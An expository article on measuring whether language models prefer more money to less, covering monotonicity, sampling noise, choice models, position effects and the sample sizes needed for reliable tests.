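# Do language models prefer more to less? Testing preferences over quantities against noise

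## Preferences over quantities and how they are elicited

Researchers ask language models about their preferences to find out whether they rank outcomes in an orderly way. Quantities make a convenient test because the right order is often clear before any experiment. For money, lives saved and many other goods, a larger amount should not be worth less than a smaller one.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would rather receive $600,000 or $800,000, and the model picks $600,000. It may prefer the smaller sum, or it may have misread the question, for example by taking the sums for debts. Models also choose their words partly at random, so it might answer differently if asked again. In some studies, researchers ask only about other pairs, calculate a number for each sum from the answers, and sometimes find that $600,000 has the higher number. The error may then come from the calculation,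 and the same model might well choose $800,000 if asked directly.

People have drawn large conclusions from such answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and concluded that large models have developed value systems of their own. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They based that comparison on estimates of how much the model values different amounts of each good, so it depends on the estimates putting those amounts in a sensible order. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, are more concerned with trust. They argue that nobody can safely rely on an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in a similar one.

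Models' preferences also matter commercially. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that purchases made through AI agents could reach $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that someone who delegates such decisions cannot specify every trade-off in advance. The model uses its own default ranking for trade-offs the instructions don't cover.

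### Preference, utility and monotonicity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". In the experiments, "preference" means a regularity in the model's answers, whether or not anything about the model is subjective.

The notation *x* ≻ *y* means that the agent prefers *x* to *y*, and *x* ∼ *y* means that it is indifferent between them. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, one of *x* ≻ *y*, *y* ≻ *x* or *x* ∼ *y* holds. They are transitive if *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z* together imply *x* ≻ *z*, with the same rule for indifference. Over a finite list of options, an agent whose preferences meet both conditions has a utility function *U*, which assigns each option a number so that *U*(*x*) > *U*(*y*) exactly when *x* ≻ *y*. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so utilities of 1, 2 and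 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 20 and 3,000.

When amounts can vary continuously, some consistent preferences cannot be represented by a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describe an agent that ranks outcomes by one good and uses a second only to break ties. For example, an agent might rank outcomes by how long a patient lives, measured to any fraction of a second, and by money only when the times are exactly equal. It wants more of both, but no amount of money makes up for even the slightest shortening of the patient's life. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents such a ranking.

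Completeness is a strong requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. For example, someone may have no view on how a car compares with a sum of money. This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between the car and $3,000 should prefer $3,001 to the car, whereas someone with no view may still have none after the extra dollar.

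Monotonicity requires that more of a good thing, all else equal, never ranks below less of it. If *g*(*n*) stands for *n* units of a good and *m* > *n*, then *g*(*n*) ≻ *g*(*m*) must not occur. For money, one would normally expect the stricter condition *g*(*m*) ≻ *g*(*n*), since there is little reason to be indifferent between $600,000 and $800,000. Because models answer partly at random, researchers have to restate the condition in terms of probabilities. Buchanan and Foster gave models pairs of investment portfolios in which one had both the higher expected return and the lower risk. They counted a model as monotone on a pair if it assigned the better portfolio the higher probability, so a model could choose the worse one 40% of the time and still pass.

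Adding a third option connects monotonicity to transitivity. Let A be $600,000, A+ be $800,000, and B be a furnished apartment in New York. If a model prefers A+ to A, as monotonicity requires, and A to B, then transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B. If it instead prefers the apartment to the $800,000, its preferences form a cycle, A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A+, and no utility function can represent them, because *U*(A+) would have to be greater than itself.

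Economists' standard illustration of why such a circle of preferences is costly is the money pump. An agent that owns the apartment pays a dollar to swap it for the $600,000, another dollar to swap that for the $800,000, and a third to get the apartment back. It now owns the same apartment but has three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Buchanan and Foster call this a direct liability for anyone whose money a model manages.

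A model can also fail one requirement while meeting the other. A model that always ranked less money above more would have transitive preferences and a valid utility function, though an unusual one. Conversely, a model can rank every pair of sums correctly when asked about them directly, yet have cyclic preferences once apartments are included in the comparison. Asking only about pairs of amounts will therefore miss some failures that appear only when the amounts are compared with an outside option.

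### When more is not better

Diminishing returns are consistent with monotonicity, though people often cite them as an exception. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they calculated for increasing amounts of a good often followed a logarithmic curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*. When *a* is positive, each extra dollar still adds utility, but less than the one before. Going from $600,000 to $800,000 adds about 0.29*a*, while going from $600 to $800,000 adds about 7.2*a*, so noise too small to reverse the second comparison may well reverse the first.

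More stops being better when the utility curve turns downward. Ajayi and colleagues took their test material from outcomes written by Mazeika and colleagues, but left out books, films and video games because each additional hour of them brings less than the one before. Diminishing returns alone would not make more hours worse. But time is limited, and at some point another hour of reading displaces something the agent would rather do.

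Possessions can also become burdens. *Utility Engineering* includes receiving a horse and receiving a kayak in its list. Twenty horses need stables and feed, so an agent can reasonably prefer one horse unless it can give the other nineteen away at no cost. Money is a safer test because an owner can leave it in the bank. It is unclear what a language model would do with $800,000, but that may affect how much weight it gives to money against other things and hardly affects which of two sums it should prefer.

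People also dispute the value of some goods. Ajayi and colleagues removed statements about the number of Muslims, Hindus or Jews in the world growing by 20% in five years, because these have no agreed better and worse direction. They also dropped jobs and careers, since people disagree about which job is better for whom. A model that prefers slower growth of some religion may hold an objectionable opinion, but it has not broken a rule of consistency.

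The hardest exceptions to spot are amounts that carry information about something else. If doctors have saved a thousand people from a disease rather than ten, then at least a thousand people had it, and a model that reads the options as news could reasonably hesitate to prefer the larger number. A related difficulty arises in choice theory, which has two standard rules for how choices should carry over between smaller and larger sets of options. Some philosophers answer apparent counterexamples by limiting the rules to cases where a change in the set tells the agent nothing new about how desirable the options are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that one can always identify those cases without already relying on rules of the same sort. Test questions about quantities raise the same worry, because the definition of monotonicity requires all else to be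 equal, and the wording of a question may not ensure that.

Ajayi and colleagues also left out all seventeen dollar amounts on the original list, from $1 to $100 million, because they wanted series of options that improve in quality, and the dollar amounts differed only in size. Whatever their results show about consistency, they apply to sums of money only by analogy.

### How a model arrives at an answer

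A language model produces text in small units called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider controls, the probability of that token is

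$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, and that step is called sampling. (The rule coincides with a random utility model, an economist's model of choice in which each option has a value plus a random disturbance.)

For a question with the answers "A" and "B", only the gap between two logits matters to their relative odds:

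$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\tau}\right)$$

If a model's logit for "A" exceeds its logit for "B" by 1, and all other tokens are ignored, it picks "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. At temperature 1, then, the model gives the lower-scoring answer in about a quarter of trials, so a single such answer is weak evidence. But no positive temperature reverses the order. If the larger sum has the higher logit under a given wording and order of options, it also has the higher probability, which can be detected with enough samples.

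The formula does not restrict the model to the two letters it is offered, and Buchanan and Foster found that one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. They could read the logits directly for open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, but for most of the closed commercial models they had to ask repeatedly and count the answers. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the logits at the last step no longer give the overall choice probability, because the final letter depends on the reasoning text, which the model also samples.

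### Ways of eliciting a preference

Researchers usually elicit preferences with a forced-choice question, which allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the options as observations about the state of the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The prompt then listed the two outcomes, labeled A and B, and ended with an instruction to reply with only one letter. They generally ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then did the same with the options swapped. Ajayi and colleagues kept the question and the swap but set the temperature to zero. For reasoning models, they replaced the last line with an invitation to think the question through first.

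Each choice is presented in both orders because some answers follow the label rather than the option. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the $3,000 answers as indifference, which the model has no other way to express. They support this by showing that averaging the two orders makes the utilities better at predicting unseen choices. This is decent evidence for averaging, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has no view, since a forced choice doesn't let it express either.

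Forced choices are one method among several, and a failure of monotonicity looks different in each.

| Method | What the model does | What a preference for less would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forced choice | Chooses between two amounts of one good | The smaller amount wins most trials, in both orders |
| Fitted utilities | Makes many choices from a mixed list; the researcher fits a number to each option | The smaller amount gets the higher number |
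| Ladder against a fixed alternative | Compares each step of a rising series with one unrelated option | A higher step wins less often than a lower one |
| Stated price | Names the sum it would pay or accept | The larger amount gets the lower price |
| Rating | Scores options on a scale | The larger amount gets the lower score |
| Budget allocation | Divides a fixed sum between goods at given prices | It buys a bundle when it could afford more of everything |
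| Behaviour | Does a task with an outcome attached to success | It works less well for the larger reward |

The textbook consumer on a budget picks the bundle *x* with the highest utility *U*(*x*) among those that cost no more than their income. Price-based methods measure willingness to pay, the highest price at which the buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying. Researchers can ask buyers for that price directly or infer it from their choices, as in an experiment on hotel-room features that Reusens and colleagues describe.

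A preference is stated when the model answers a question about the options at issue, and inferred when a researcher derives it from other answers or from conduct. The literature does not use these terms uniformly. Mazeika and colleagues class forced choices as stated preferences, while Buchanan and Foster call the same kind of one-letter answer a revealed preference, the economist's term for what someone's choices show. The distinction matters in practice for quantities because a ranking of $600,000 against $800,000 can come entirely from comparisons of each sum with other things. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 possible pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues select only some of them because asking about all of them would take many queries.

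Behaviour is the most indirect evidence, and perhaps the most relevant for safety. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) object that even a consistent ranking of outcomes does not establish that the preferred outcome motivates the model to act. They had models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a fictional competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Other models then judged the texts' quality without seeing which outcome was at stake.

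The methods can disagree even when each works as intended. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models' direct choices between two gambles with the selling prices the same models set for each gamble in separate conversations. One gamble offered a good chance of a small payoff and the other a smaller chance of a large one. Models sometimes chose the safer gamble but set a higher price for the riskier one. Inconsistent answers were rare when one gamble was simply better than the other. The way of asking seems to matter most when two considerations conflict, whereas a choice between $600,000 and $800,000 involves only the amount of money.

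## Sources of noise and what they can explain

Even when the choice is as simple as $600,000 or $800,000, a model can give different answers on different occasions. Random sampling is the most obvious reason and the easiest to deal with. If a model picks the larger sum with probability *p*, its win rate over *n* independent answers will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so quadrupling the number of answers halves the error. With open-weight models, researchers don't need to sample because they can read the probabilities directly. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, Buchanan and Foster asked each question 20 to 50 times.

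### Variation that repetition does not remove

Repeating a question with the options in the same order doesn't remove order bias. If a model favors whichever option comes first, even a thousand answers in one order measure only the combined effect of this bias and the model's preference, which is why researchers swap the options.

Wording works the same way, except that a question has only two orders but can be worded in many ways. Mazeika and colleagues checked how much wording matters for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos and odd capitalization, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long extracts from software-engineering tasks. They refitted the utilities after each change, and the new utilities correlated strongly with the old ones.

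A high correlation between differently worded versions is good evidence that a model's broad ranking survives rewording, but weak evidence about the order of amounts that lie close together. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each rewording adds an independent random shift to every utility, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two versions would then correlate at 0.99, but two amounts whose underlying utilities differ by 0.05 would come out in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

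A hosted model can also respond differently to identical requests. A commenter on LessWrong repeatedly asked GPT-4o mini to choose between $30 and saving a person's life, and looked at both the answers and their probabilities. Sometimes the probabilities were near 60/40 for the money, and sometimes they were near 90/10 for the person. Several requests in a row tended to return the same split. When the lead researcher of the original study tried the question, the model chose the person more than 95% of the time, so the problem may be uncommon. It is serious when it occurs, because the two splits favor different options. Someone who asked only while the service was returning the first split would have concluded that the model prefers $30 to a human life.

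Rounding is one known cause of such variation. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling at the same time. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines, which sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different completions. After engineers made the arithmetic independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 completions were identical.

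The completions in that test first diverged around the 103rd token, though, so rounding should rarely change a one-letter answer. Rounding also seems a poor explanation for what the commenter saw, because going from 60% for the money to 10% means the gap between two logits changed by about 2.6, which is a lot for rounding. The provider may have been running more than one version of the model, but an outsider can't check that.

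Fitting utilities adds error when the model has compared two sums only with other options, never with each other. Repeating the same questions, however often, may not settle which sum it prefers. Asking it to choose between the two sums, or to compare them with new options, would help more.

### Four models of noisy choice

Whether noise can explain a wrong answer depends on the kind of noise. Economists have studied this in humans, partly by looking at how often people choose dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, as $800,000 dominates $600,000.

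The simplest model has a constant error rate, and the economists David Harless and Colin Camerer used a version of it. The agent knows which option it prefers, but with probability ω its hand slips and it chooses at random. Economists call such a slip a tremble. The probability of choosing the dominated option is

$$P(\text{less}) = \frac{\omega}{2}$$

and it doesn't depend on how much worse that option is.

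John Hey and Chris Orme instead added a random error to the difference between the two utilities, which makes mistakes common when the options are close and rare when they are far apart. In the Bradley–Terry model, a widely used relative of theirs, the error follows a logistic distribution:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{U(x)-U(y)}{s}\right)}$$

Here *s* sets the amount of noise. If utility is the natural logarithm of the sum of money and *s* is 1, the model picks each sum with a probability equal to its share of the total on offer. It would choose $800,000 over $600,000 with probability 800,000/1,400,000, or about 57%.

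The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their data, attaches the noise to the options. Each option's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the higher draw wins:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

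The random preference model has no errors in this sense. The agent draws a complete ranking of the options at random each time and follows it faithfully, so that

$$P(x \succ y) = \Pr\left[U_\theta(x) > U_\theta(y)\right]$$

where θ is the randomly drawn taste. An agent might value apartments highly on one occasion and hardly at all on the next, so its choices between the apartment and $600,000 would vary. But if every ranking it could draw puts more money above less, it never picks the smaller sum.

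The predictions below are for two pairs of sums, with a tremble rate ω of 10%, logarithmic utility, *s* equal to 1, and a standard deviation of 1 for each option in Thurstone's model.

| Model | Picks $600,000 over $800,000 | Picks $600 over $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tremble | 5% | 5% |
| Bradley–Terry | 43% | 0.07% |
| Thurstone, equal noise | 42% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Random preference | Never | Never |

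Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, gave people the same decision problems twice and compared three of these approaches. Harless and Camerer's model generally did poorly. The random preference model could not explain the few violations of dominance that people committed, while Hey and Orme's model predicted too many because it treats a dominated option like any other slightly worse one. People seem to notice dominance when it is obvious, and then they rarely choose the dominated option, even if the difference is small.

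Noise models can be combined to address their individual shortcomings, for instance by assuming that an agent draws a ranking at random and then occasionally makes a mistake in following it. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, estimated various combinations on data from two samples of 46 people. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models and found that the noise model can matter more than the utility theory for predicting people's choices.

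Varying the gap between the sums shows which kind of noise a language model has. If it picks the smaller sum 5% of the time whether the alternative is a third larger or a thousand times larger, its errors are trembles. If its errors disappear as the gap grows, something like Bradley–Terry fits better. Both kinds of error are compatible with a stable preference for more.

### Sampling as a random utility model

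The randomness in a language model's sampling has a known form, and it matches one of these models exactly. Give every token *i* a total score

$$V_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

where *u*ᵢ is its logit, τ is the temperature, and εᵢ is an independent random disturbance. Each disturbance comes from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below ε is exp(−*e*^(−ε)). The token with the highest total wins.

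Token *i* beats token *j* when ε*ⱼ* is less than (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)/τ + εᵢ. For a given value of εᵢ, the probability that it beats all the others is the product of one such term for each rival. To get the overall probability, multiply that product by the density of εᵢ, which is *e*^(−ε) exp(−*e*^(−ε)), and integrate over all its possible values. The exponents add up, and the result is

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\left(-K e^{-\varepsilon}\right)d\varepsilon, \qquad K = \sum_j \exp\left(\frac{u_j-u_i}{\tau}\right)$$

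where the sum now includes *i* itself. Substituting *t* = *e*^(−ε) turns this into a standard integral:

$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K} = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

This is the softmax formula. When the only options are "A" and "B", it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the amount of noise.

The derivation establishes the effect of sampling, but it is no evidence that a model has values, because it works for any set of logits, including those of a model that answers nonsense. The logits are also for the letters "A" and "B" in one prompt, and they may change when the options swap places. To infer the value of an outcome from the logits, Buchanan and Foster have to assume that a given difference in value changes the logits by the same amount in every prompt.

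Monotonicity restricts the order of the choice probabilities and not their level, because temperature changes the level but not the order. Suppose a model picks the smaller sum 10% of the time at temperature 1. Its logit for the larger sum is then about 2.2 higher. A different temperature would change the 10% without changing the model, so the figure doesn't measure whether the model respects monotonicity. If the model instead picks the smaller sum 60% of the time, its logit for the smaller sum is about 0.4 higher, which violates monotonicity. Halving the temperature would raise the share to 69%.

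The 50% mark matters for many other kinds of noise too. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) consider a person who has a stable value for a gamble. An experimenter can measure that value by offering a choice or by asking for a price, and one method may be much noisier than the other. The paper proves that if both kinds of noise are symmetric around zero, they can move the probability of favoring the gamble over a given sum toward 50% but not past it. The probabilities under the two methods are therefore on the same side of 50%.

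The same researchers show that without symmetry, any combination of probabilities is possible, even if the errors average out to zero. Sampling noise is symmetric, because the difference between two Gumbel disturbances is as likely to be positive as negative, but misreadings need not be. A model that reasons in writing before it answers and mistakes the sums for debts in 60% of its attempts would pick the smaller sum 60% of the time, even if it values money normally. More sampling would only confirm the 60%, and finding the cause would require reading the reasoning or rewording the question.

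People do cross the halfway mark in some experiments. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered a choice between two gambles, each with three possible prizes:

| Gamble | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $8 | 95% chance of $99 |
| Worse | 5% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $91 | 92% chance of $99 |

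For any amount, the better gamble gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, yet most people chose the worse one. Symmetric noise can't explain this, because if everyone's probability of choosing the worse gamble were below one half, the average would be too. People probably chose it because it shows two large prizes while the better gamble shows only one, and it takes some arithmetic to see that the second large prize doesn't make up for the lower chance of $99. A model needs no such arithmetic to compare $600,000 with $800,000, so a majority for the smaller sum would be stranger.

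How much noise can explain also depends on how much data there is and how detailed it is. In many experiments, people choose the safer of two gambles more often than the prices they set would suggest. O'Donoghue and colleagues used overall percentages from 323 earlier experiments and found that only about 20% of the experiments were statistically distinguishable from stable preferences with noise, even under fairly strong assumptions. But when they used data that linked each person's choices to the prices that person set, and assumed normally distributed errors, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data.

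### When one option is noisier than another

Researchers often compare each sum with a third option, and there the noise can make the better sum look worse. Let A be $600,000, with a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Let A+ be $800,000, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The alternative B, a furnished apartment, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Thurstone's formula gives

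$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.02}}\right) \approx 1.00$$

$$P(A^+ \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{4.01}}\right) \approx 0.73$$

$$P(A^+ \succ A) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{4.01}}\right) \approx 0.54$$

The model values the larger sum more on average and would choose it over the smaller one in 54% of direct comparisons. But the win rate against the apartment falls from nearly 100% for the smaller sum to 73% for the larger, because the draws for the larger sum are so spread out that they often fall below the apartment's value, though they also often land far above it. Someone who saw only the comparisons with the apartment might therefore wrongly conclude that the model prefers less money.

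If the win rate had fallen from above 50% to below it, unequal noise alone could not have explained the fall. In Thurstone's formula, an option wins more than 50% of the time exactly when its mean is higher, whatever the variances. If the $800,000 had won only 45% of its comparisons with the apartment, its mean would have to be lower than the apartment's, and therefore lower than that of the $600,000.

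A model with equal noise everywhere cannot explain even the fall to 73%. In Bradley–Terry, a lower win rate against the same alternative always means a lower utility, so fitting it to these numbers would rank $600,000 above $800,000. Equal noise also implies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which the example violates. In *Stochastically more risk averse*, Wilcox (2007) notes that economists' models of risky choice typically assume equal noise, and proposes an alternative, contextual utility, in which the amount of noise varies. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a separate variance for each outcome, so their method can at least represent a case like this one.

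It is hard to see why $800,000 should be twenty times as noisy as $600,000. Such a difference is more realistic when the better option is also less familiar or more vaguely described. In a language model, the extra noise could come from changes in wording, or from written reasoning that varies between attempts. It can't come from sampling a single-letter answer to a fixed prompt, because the Gumbel disturbances have the same spread for every token.

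Win rates can also dip without any randomness. Buchanan and Foster assume that value moves the logits by the same amount in every prompt, but it may not. If value moves the logits less in a prompt that mentions the better option, the logit gap shrinks and the win rate drifts toward 50%, even though the model values that option more. Here too, the win rate stays on the same side of 50%. A dip in a test for ordered trends, which looks for a steady rise in win rates along a ladder, therefore may not mean that the model prefers less.

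### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues treat answering "A" in both orders as indifference, and they argue that models have learned to use the letter to express it. GPT-4o tends to use "A" for this, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to use "B". If this is right, position effects are evidence about the model's preferences rather than a bias that hides them.

Let *d* be the amount by which the content of option *x* raises its log-odds against option *y*, and let α be the amount by which the label "A" raises the log-odds of the option that carries it. The log-odds of the answer "A" are α + *d* when *x* comes first and α − *d* after the swap, so the model favors "A" in both orders whenever *d* lies between −α and α. Consistent "A" answers therefore show that the preference is weaker than the label effect, and a strong label effect can hide a fairly strong preference.

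With *d* = 1 and no position effect, the model would choose *x* about 73% of the time. With a position effect of α = 3, it answers "A" 98% of the time when *x* is listed first and 88% when *x* is listed second, much like a model that always answers "A". Averaged over the two orders, *x* wins only 55% of the time. At temperature zero, the model answers "A" in both orders, so the average is exactly 50% and the answers show no sign of the preference.

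If position adds the same amount in both orders, averaging preserves the direction of the preference, so *x* is above 50% exactly when *d* is positive. But averaging also shrinks the preference toward indifference. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by working with log-odds. They subtract the log-odds of "A" in the swapped order from the log-odds of "A" in the original order, then halve the difference. In the example, the log-odds are 4 in the original order and 2 in the swapped order, so the result is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the correct value of *d*.

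Averaging over both orders improves predictions, which is the main evidence for the claim. Any position effect that adds the same amount in both orders would produce this improvement, because averaging cancels it. We therefore can't use the improvement to tell whether the effect is a deliberate sign of indifference or a habit left over from training.

Buchanan and Foster tested this more directly by offering models two copies of the same portfolio, which gave them nothing to choose between. Most models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, picked one letter almost every time. Two small open-weight models were more evenly split. The less likely letter got about 42% of the probability assigned to the two letters in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and about 40% in Gemma 2. This supports part of the claim, since many models respond to indifference by giving the same letter, but it doesn't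 show that every model that does this is indifferent.

GPT-4o's answers about money and a car fit either reading. Its choice switches somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, and its answer of "A" in both orders at $3,000 shows that the switch is gradual. Mazeika and colleagues report only these three sums, and the model might also answer "A" in both orders at $4,000. If it did, and it also preferred $4,000 to $3,000, it could not be strictly indifferent between the car and the money at both sums.

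A better check is to compare how often the model answers "A" in the two orders. If the model is truly indifferent, the two rates are equal. In the example they are 98% and 88%, and roughly 100 answers in each order would usually be enough to detect the difference.

A model that answers "A" in both orders when choosing between two sums of money is not showing a preference for less, but it could still lose money. Buchanan and Foster point out that a position effect loses nothing when the two portfolios are identical, but a model that always takes the first of two different sums will choose $600,000 over $800,000 whenever the smaller one comes first.

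### How many answers a test needs

The basic test is whether the model chooses the smaller sum in more than half of the trials, by a wider margin than chance would explain. If it chooses the smaller sum in 120 of 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the choice probability runs from about 53% to 67%. This interval excludes 50%, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

The figure of 200 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose a model's true choice probability for one of the sums is 0.40, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of telling that apart from 0.50, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The required number of independent answers is approximately

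$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.4\times 0.6}}{0.5-0.4}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The number grows quickly as the probability approaches one half. Telling 0.45 from 0.50 takes about 780 answers, and 0.49 from 0.50 nearly 20,000.

Most pairs need far fewer answers. If the larger sum wins 15 out of 20, that is enough to reject an even split. Close pairs are harder to judge. If a model picks the smaller sum 40% of the time, it satisfies monotonicity, but the smaller sum would still win a majority of Mazeika and colleagues' usual 20 answers in about 13% of cases, ignoring position effects. With 200 answers, that would happen less than once in 500 cases.

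Testing more pairs creates more chances for a false alarm. The seventeen dollar amounts on Mazeika and colleagues' list form 136 pairs. If a model were indifferent on every pair, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would still flag about seven, and the model would appear to prefer the smaller sum in roughly half of those. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. Distinguishing a choice rate of 0.40 from 0.50 then takes about 480 answers per pair instead of 194. Screening all the pairs with a few answers each and then collecting new answers for the suspicious ones usually takes fewer answers overall. The second test should exclude the screening answers, because the researcher selected those pairs for having unusual answers.

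All of these numbers assume that the answers are independent, but answers from a hosted model may not be. Suppose the model switches between the two states that the LessWrong commenter saw, spending equal time in each, and chooses the money 60% of the time in one state and 10% in the other. If 200 answers were collected in ten bursts of 20, and the state stayed the same within each burst, they would carry about as much information as 32 independent answers. Spreading the requests over hours or days is an easy precaution.

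At temperature zero, the model gives its highest-scoring answer every time, apart from rare differences in rounding. 200 repeats of one prompt therefore amount to a single observation, and a binomial interval around "200 out of 200" would be meaningless. The observation shows which letter has the higher logit, but not by how much.

Ajayi and colleagues' setting requires temperature zero, where a researcher has to change the prompt to learn more. If the model chooses the larger sum under 34 of 40 wordings, each tried in both orders, the result describes how far the preference depends on wording. But the 40 wordings are not a random sample of all the ways to ask the question, so another researcher's 40 might give a different count.

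## Asking a model to choose between two amounts

The most direct test of monotonicity puts both amounts in one question. The model reads "You receive $600,000" and "You receive $800,000", picks one by letter, and answers again with the options swapped. Because the options differ only in the amount, a model that picks $600,000 in most trials, counting both orders, either prefers the smaller sum or has misread the question.

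Asking a model to choose between two amounts requires fewer assumptions than inferring its preference from how it compares each amount with something else. If a model chooses $800,000 over a furnished apartment less often than it chooses $600,000 over the apartment, it may still prefer the larger sum. Its choices about that sum may be noisier, or value may affect the logits less in that prompt. In a direct question, only the sign of the logit gap matters, and the sign doesn't depend on how strongly value affects the logits.

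A correct answer is weaker evidence than a reversal, because a model could pick $800,000 simply for being the bigger number. Asking about debts is an easy way to check for this, since a model that values money should choose the larger gain but the smaller debt, whereas one that just picks bigger numbers would choose the larger figure both times. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how a model's deployment context changes its preferences, included outcomes in which someone gets or owes a sum, with both gains and debts ranging from $1 to $100 million.

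### Testing every pair of seventeen sums

Mazeika and colleagues' list has 17 dollar amounts, from $1 to $100 million, which form 136 pairs. Most of these pairs should be easy to choose between, because each amount is on average about 3.2 times the one before it, and only 16 of the pairs are neighbors on the list.

One workable design is to present each pair in four wordings and both orders, and collect ten answers to each of the eight prompts. That makes 80 answers per pair and 10,880 in total, each a single letter. The first wording could be a question about which sum the model would rather receive, and the second could be Mazeika and colleagues' question about states of the world. The third could replace the labels "A" and "B", and the fourth could put the question at the end of a longer conversation. With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the logits once for each of the 1,088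 prompts instead of collecting repeated answers.

The screening flags a pair if the model picks the smaller sum in at least 48 of the 80 answers. A model that was indifferent between the two sums and answered at random would reach that threshold slightly less than 5% of the time. If it were indifferent on every pair, the screening would produce about seven false alarms. All of them would look like preferences for less money, because the screening does not flag pairs where the model favors the larger sum. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so anything from two to twelve would be unremarkable. Fewer than one in a thousand screenings would produce no false alarms.

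Few real models should come near seven. A model that picked the smaller sum 40% of the time on every pair would trigger an alarm in only a few of every hundred screenings. An indifferent model that always answered "A" would trigger none, because the options are swapped so that each sum is "A" half the time and gets exactly 40 of the 80 answers.

Each flagged pair needs new answers to confirm the result. The researcher could collect 200 per pair, half in each order, spread over several days and including wordings that the screening did not use. With seven flagged pairs, dividing the 5% risk by seven means that the model has to pick the smaller sum in at least 118 of the 200 new trials to confirm a reversal. An indifferent model would then have at most about a 5% chance of producing even one confirmed reversal. If a model really picked the smaller sum 65% of the time on a flagged pair, the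 second test would confirm the reversal about 97% of the time.

Mild reversals are harder to detect. If the true rate is 60%, the screening flags the pair only about 55% of the time, and the second test confirms about 64% of the pairs it receives. Together, the two tests would miss roughly two in three such reversals, so a researcher who wants to detect them needs a larger screening.

Checking which sums the alarms involve also helps. Each sum belongs to sixteen pairs, but seven alarms raised by chance would involve any given sum less than once on average. If one sum appears in five of the seven, the model probably has trouble with that number.

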